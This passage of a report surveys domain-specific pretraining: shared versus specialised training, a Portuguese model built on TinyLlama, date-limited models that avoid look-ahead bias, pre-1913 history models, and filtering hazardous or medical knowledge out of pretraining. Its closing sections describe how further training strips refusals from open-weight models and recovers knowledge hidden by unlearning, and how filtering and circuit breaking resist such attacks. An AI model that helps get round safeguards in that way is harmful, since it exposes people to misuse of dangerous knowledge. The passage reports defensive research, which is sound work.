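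The case is much stronger for a company that is going to pretrain a model anyway. It can replace 1 or 2% of its general text with domain data at almost no extra cost. An owner of private data could supply the text to such a company, if it is willing to share it.

### Dividing computation between shared and specialised training

Seto and colleagues, at Apple, studied a developer who needs models for many domains and pays for all of the training. They sorted a web corpus into 16 groups of similar documents, trained one model on the whole corpus, and then trained a separate copy of it on each group. A router sends each new document to the copy for its group. If the shared stage uses D tokens and each copy trains on D′ more, training takes D + 16D′ tokens in total.

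Every shared token helps all 16 models, while a specialised token helps only one. Splitting therefore pays only once a specialised token lowers the loss in its own domain more than 16 times as much as another shared token would. The team fitted a formula to find the best point:

loss = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D′^α₁ + c D^α₂) + B N^(−κ)

N is the number of parameters, and the other letters except E_Δ are constants. Shared and specialised tokens both reduce the third term, at different rates. E_Δ is a part of the loss that shared training can't remove, however long it lasts. It shrinks as the specialised data or the model grows, and it plays a role similar to Barnett's transfer gap.

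An experiment with invented phone books shows where such a limit can come from. The team trained a tiny network on two books of 80,000 entries each. When the books had at most half their entries in common and training time was short, accuracy was highest with 20 to 40% of the training shared. Accuracy fell with more sharing because a single network of that size couldn't memorise both books. When the two books were identical, sharing all the training worked best.

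For language models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total of 720 billion training tokens, the formula gave 340 billion tokens as the best length for the shared stage, which left about 24 billion for each copy. Seto and colleagues compared these copies with a single model trained on all 720 billion tokens, using scientific papers, mathematics, court documents, code and medical papers. The specialised copies had 9.33% lower perplexity on average. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this corresponds to a loss about 0.1 lower.

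The team also tried skipping the shared stage. At 1.3 billion parameters, copies trained from scratch on their own groups did much worse than either alternative. At 125 million parameters, skipping it worked better, because such small models already had plenty of data for their size. PubMedBERT, which was about that small, also did well without general text.

These results are consistent with the advice to introduce domain data early, even though the specialised stage comes last. The 16 groups together make up the general corpus, and the team made them roughly equal in size, so each supplies about 6% of the shared training. Every copy has therefore trained on a small share of its own domain from the beginning, much as in specialised pretraining. The main difference is that each group has plenty of text, so there is less need to repeat it.

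A single bank can't spread the cost of a shared stage over 16 models, but it can download a general model instead of paying for that stage. Several hospitals could also pay for one together. Seto and colleagues suggest that owners could train the first model on data they can share, then each train their own copy on their private data.

### A Portuguese model with an English start

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* shows how much starting from a freely available general model can help, even when that model was trained on another language. The team continued pretraining TinyLlama, an English model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They also trained the same network from random weights on the same text. They scored the models on 14 Portuguese tasks, using a combined scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

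| Model | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 120 billion Portuguese | 11.7 |
| From scratch, two passes | 240 billion Portuguese | 14.9 |
| TinyLlama | 1 trillion English | 17.4 |
| TinyLlama, trained for longer | 2 trillion English | 20.9 |
| TinyLlama, then Portuguese | 1 trillion English, 120 billion Portuguese | 27.1 |

Continued pretraining did much better than training from scratch, and even the English model beat both models trained only on Portuguese. Half of the tasks are translations of existing tests, which may have helped the models trained first on English. The from-scratch run also used a different learning rate, and the paper doesn't report a search for the best one.

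The best-scoring model had trained on more than nine times as many tokens as the from-scratch model with one pass, so the comparison doesn't show which start is better for the same amount of computation. It still matches the choice most owners face, because TinyLlama's weights are free. The last two rows also show how much the right text matters. Another trillion tokens of English raised the original English model's score by 3.5 points, while 120 billion tokens of Portuguese raised it by 9.7.

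## Models built to lack certain knowledge

TinyLlama was a good starting point for a Portuguese model because much of its English training carried over. Some owners instead want a model that has never learned certain things, and a general model has usually learned them already. Fine-tuning can add knowledge and change how the model answers, but it doesn't reliably delete anything. A larger general model doesn't help, since it has usually been trained on even more of the unwanted text.

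### Look-ahead bias

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a language model can predict share prices from the news. To avoid waiting years for new prices, the analyst gives the model headlines from 2015 and compares its forecasts with what happened next. But a general model trained in 2024 was also trained on news from 2016. If it predicts that a company's shares will fall, it may be drawing on reports of a scandal that broke six months later. Because of this problem, which researchers call *look-ahead bias*, the model would do well in the test but badly with real money.

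Telling a model to ignore later events isn't enough. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites earlier studies that found the bias even with such instructions. Masking parts of the text reduces the bias but may damage the text's meaning. Fine-tuning on old documents doesn't work either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a fixed cutoff date, notes that a fine-tuned modern model has no real cutoff. It also cites an argument by Underwood and others that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism.

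The remaining option is to train only on text from before the date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this for every year from 1999 to 2024, producing a series of encoders called ChronoBERT and a series of text generators called ChronoGPT. The 1999 models started from random weights, and each later model continued training from the previous year's. This is safe because the previous year's model had seen only text from before the new model's cutoff.

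The team had only 7 billion tokens of good text from before 2000, so they trained on it repeatedly, making more than 70 passes for ChronoBERT, an encoder, and about 10 for ChronoGPT, a text generator. ChronoBERT still did well. On GLUE, a set of eight language tasks, its 1999 version averaged 84.7, about the same as BERT's 84.5 and less than two points below Llama 3.1 8B, which is over 50 times larger. ChronoGPT did less well. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for an everyday scene, its 1999 version scored 37%, compared with 48% for GPT-2 XL, an older general model of about the same size. Guessing would score 25%. More training on the same text didn't help, and the team blames the shortage of dated text.

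They also checked for leaks of later information by prompting each model for the names of US presidents. No model gave the name of a first-term president elected after its cutoff. Five correctly gave Donald Trump for 2025, but they were probably repeating the name of a recent president. When the prompt was a sentence about the 2020 pandemic with a gap to fill, most of the models with cutoffs before 2020 filled it with "influenza".

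### How much the bias matters for share prices

He and colleagues then tested the models on financial news from 2008 to 2023. Each language model converted a day's headlines about a company into numbers, and a simple regression used those numbers to predict the next day's return. The team simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest predictions and betting against the tenth with the lowest. They measured success with the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary. In their March 2025 draft, they report a ratio of 4.80 for ChronoBERT and 4.90 for Llama 3.1, with no significant difference.

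Llama's size and knowledge of later events together barely improved the forecasts, so the bias from that knowledge was probably small here. But Llama only supplied a numerical summary of the headlines, and the regression made the forecasts. The bias could be much larger when a chatbot makes the forecast itself, because it can draw on its memory of what happened.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT, which can be used to test that case. Suppose a dated model predicts the direction of a share price correctly 52% of the time and an ordinary model of similar size is correct 60% of the time. The eight-point gap can't all be attributed to look-ahead bias, because the ordinary model may be better at language. According to the paper, limiting the training text by date makes a model weaker.

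Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, tried to reduce that weakness by training on far more text. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens of web text in chronological order, with a saved version for each year from 2013 to 2024. They write that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance "very little", but their 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and basic knowledge, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and 66.1% for the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Gemma 3 1B, a quarter of the size, scored 58.5%.

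Still, the date limit can't explain that gap, because the 2024 version trained on text up to December 2024, nearly two years after LLaMA came out. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale, and a larger budget could probably close much of it for recent cutoffs. It would help less with a cutoff of 1999, because nobody can produce more text from before 2000.

A bank that wants to test a trading idea doesn't have to pay for this pretraining. Kelly and colleagues have released their yearly models, so the bank can download one whose training data ends before the test period and fine-tune it on documents from before the same cutoff. Only one careful developer has to train the models from random weights, and everyone else can fine-tune them.

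### Models that stop before the First World War

Historians and economists have used much earlier training cutoffs because they want models that reflect how people wrote and thought at the time, without hindsight. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, the Ranke-4B family has 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

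In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. They also built a new tokenizer, because an existing one could have introduced modern vocabulary. Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*.

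Luo and colleagues compared these models with two modern ones. They also had Claude rewrite part of HellaSwag in the style and setting of an earlier century, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier school science questions | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in older English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
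| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

The history models are weak for their size on standard tests. Talkie needed eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL to match it on HellaSwag. But some of the gap comes from the language of the tests. When the team rewrote questions in older English, Qwen3-4B lost 12 points and talkie came within two points of it. The gap is over 20 points on school science questions, which the team didn't rewrite. Talkie's makers have also released a modern twin, listed on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. It has the same design and used the same amount of training computation, so it should allow a fairer comparison than Qwen does.

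Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a model. TypewriterLM could produce facts about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. Luo and colleagues traced this to the library's records, which sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of an old journal passed the filter. They also note that talkie correctly named the US president in 1936. In their test of historical events, the chat versions of both models recalled at most 0.1% of events after their cutoffs when the judge required the right year. But TypewriterLM recalled only about 6% of events before its cutoff by the same standard, so the test could easily miss things the model had read.

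Chat training can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers usually take example answers from modern models. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues accepted only example answers made from the words of a source passage published before 1913 and a short list of common function words. Their models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a history model that learned from a modern model's answers.

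### A test with a 1911 cutoff

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed using such a model to test for artificial general intelligence. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that the developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Existing general models can't be used for this test because their training data already includes descriptions of the theory.

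The closest existing models are very far from passing. *GPT-1905* describes a model with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that stops just before Einstein's first papers on relativity. In Luo's comparison, a related model with a 1900 cutoff answered 36.7% of the easier school science questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Either result would be hard to interpret. A model might fail because it had too little to learn from, since FineWeb, the web collection that Kelly's team used, contains 15 trillion tokens, about 280 times as much as TypewriterLM's corpus. A model could also succeed because a single misdated physics journal in its training data contained the answer. Luo and colleagues list this test among those that need a model without leaks, and they expect leaks to get harder to prevent as the models grow.

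### Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining

Developers of open-weight models have a different reason to leave out certain knowledge. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and a little training is often enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A model that never learned the dangerous material should be harder to misuse.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on potentially harmful biology knowledge, which they measured with relatively harmless stand-in questions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all of these, which made up 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged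 documents in the last stage of training, and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation.

The filtered models did much worse on the hazardous topics, and no better than chance on one form of the test. The team then trained them on the kind of material that the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, applied to finished models, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't a large amount in absolute terms, and it is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. They think that good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

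The team found no loss of general ability from filtering on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for stronger models. Even the unfiltered model was weaker than other open models of its size, because the team had stopped training early to save money for more experiments.

When the input included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it as well as you would expect an ordinary model to. A search tool could therefore supply much of what filtering removed, which limits what filtering can prevent. For a closed model this can be an advantage, because the provider could give a trusted laboratory access to a database that other users can't reach.

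Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. For example, removing rude or toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from being rude. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

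### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their best method replaced each medical token with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict the marker. A news story could lose a sentence about a disease and keep the rest.

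The filter worked better as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than an ordinary model in biology, with no visible drop in other subjects. It was also easier to teach to refuse medical questions than an ordinary model was, possibly because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

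To find the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford trained their own small classifier from scratch. It scored an F1 of 89.4% on web documents, compared with 81.2% for one built on ModernBERT-large, a bigger general encoder. Most of the gain came from a different network design and training method, though they present it as a win for domain-specific pretraining. Switching half of the pretraining text to medical papers lowered the score slightly, from 88.0% to 87.7%.

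### Removing knowledge from a finished model

If developers could delete knowledge from a trained model, they wouldn't need to train a new one from scratch to keep that knowledge out. Methods that try to delete it are called *unlearning*. Typically, the developer trains the model further so that its internal response to the unwanted subject becomes useless while its response to other text stays the same.

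Rathi and Radford compared their filter with RMU, a well-known unlearning method from 2024. At first, the unlearned model seemed to have less of the targeted knowledge than the filtered models. But when they trained both kinds on medical papers, the unlearned model needed only one thirteenth as many tokens as the best filtered model to catch up with an ordinary model. The difference grew with model size. This fits the view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights.

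Newer methods have improved on this, though it is unclear by how much. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at the same initial level of forgetting and reports that later training recovers less knowledge when its technique is added to an existing method. But in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), the proposed method for image generators was about as easy to reverse as earlier ones when the attacker used Adam, a very common training algorithm. Neither result includes a comparison with a filtered model, so there is still no good evidence that unlearning can replace filtering.

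Developers can combine data filtering with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, which made the models much worse at using hazardous information supplied in the input. The combination still failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Few developers have described filters this thorough for their own products. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal details and sexual content from the pretraining data, and leaves detection of individual harms for later. An owner who needs a model that lacks particular knowledge may therefore have to pay for the pretraining, unless a research group has already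 released a suitable one.
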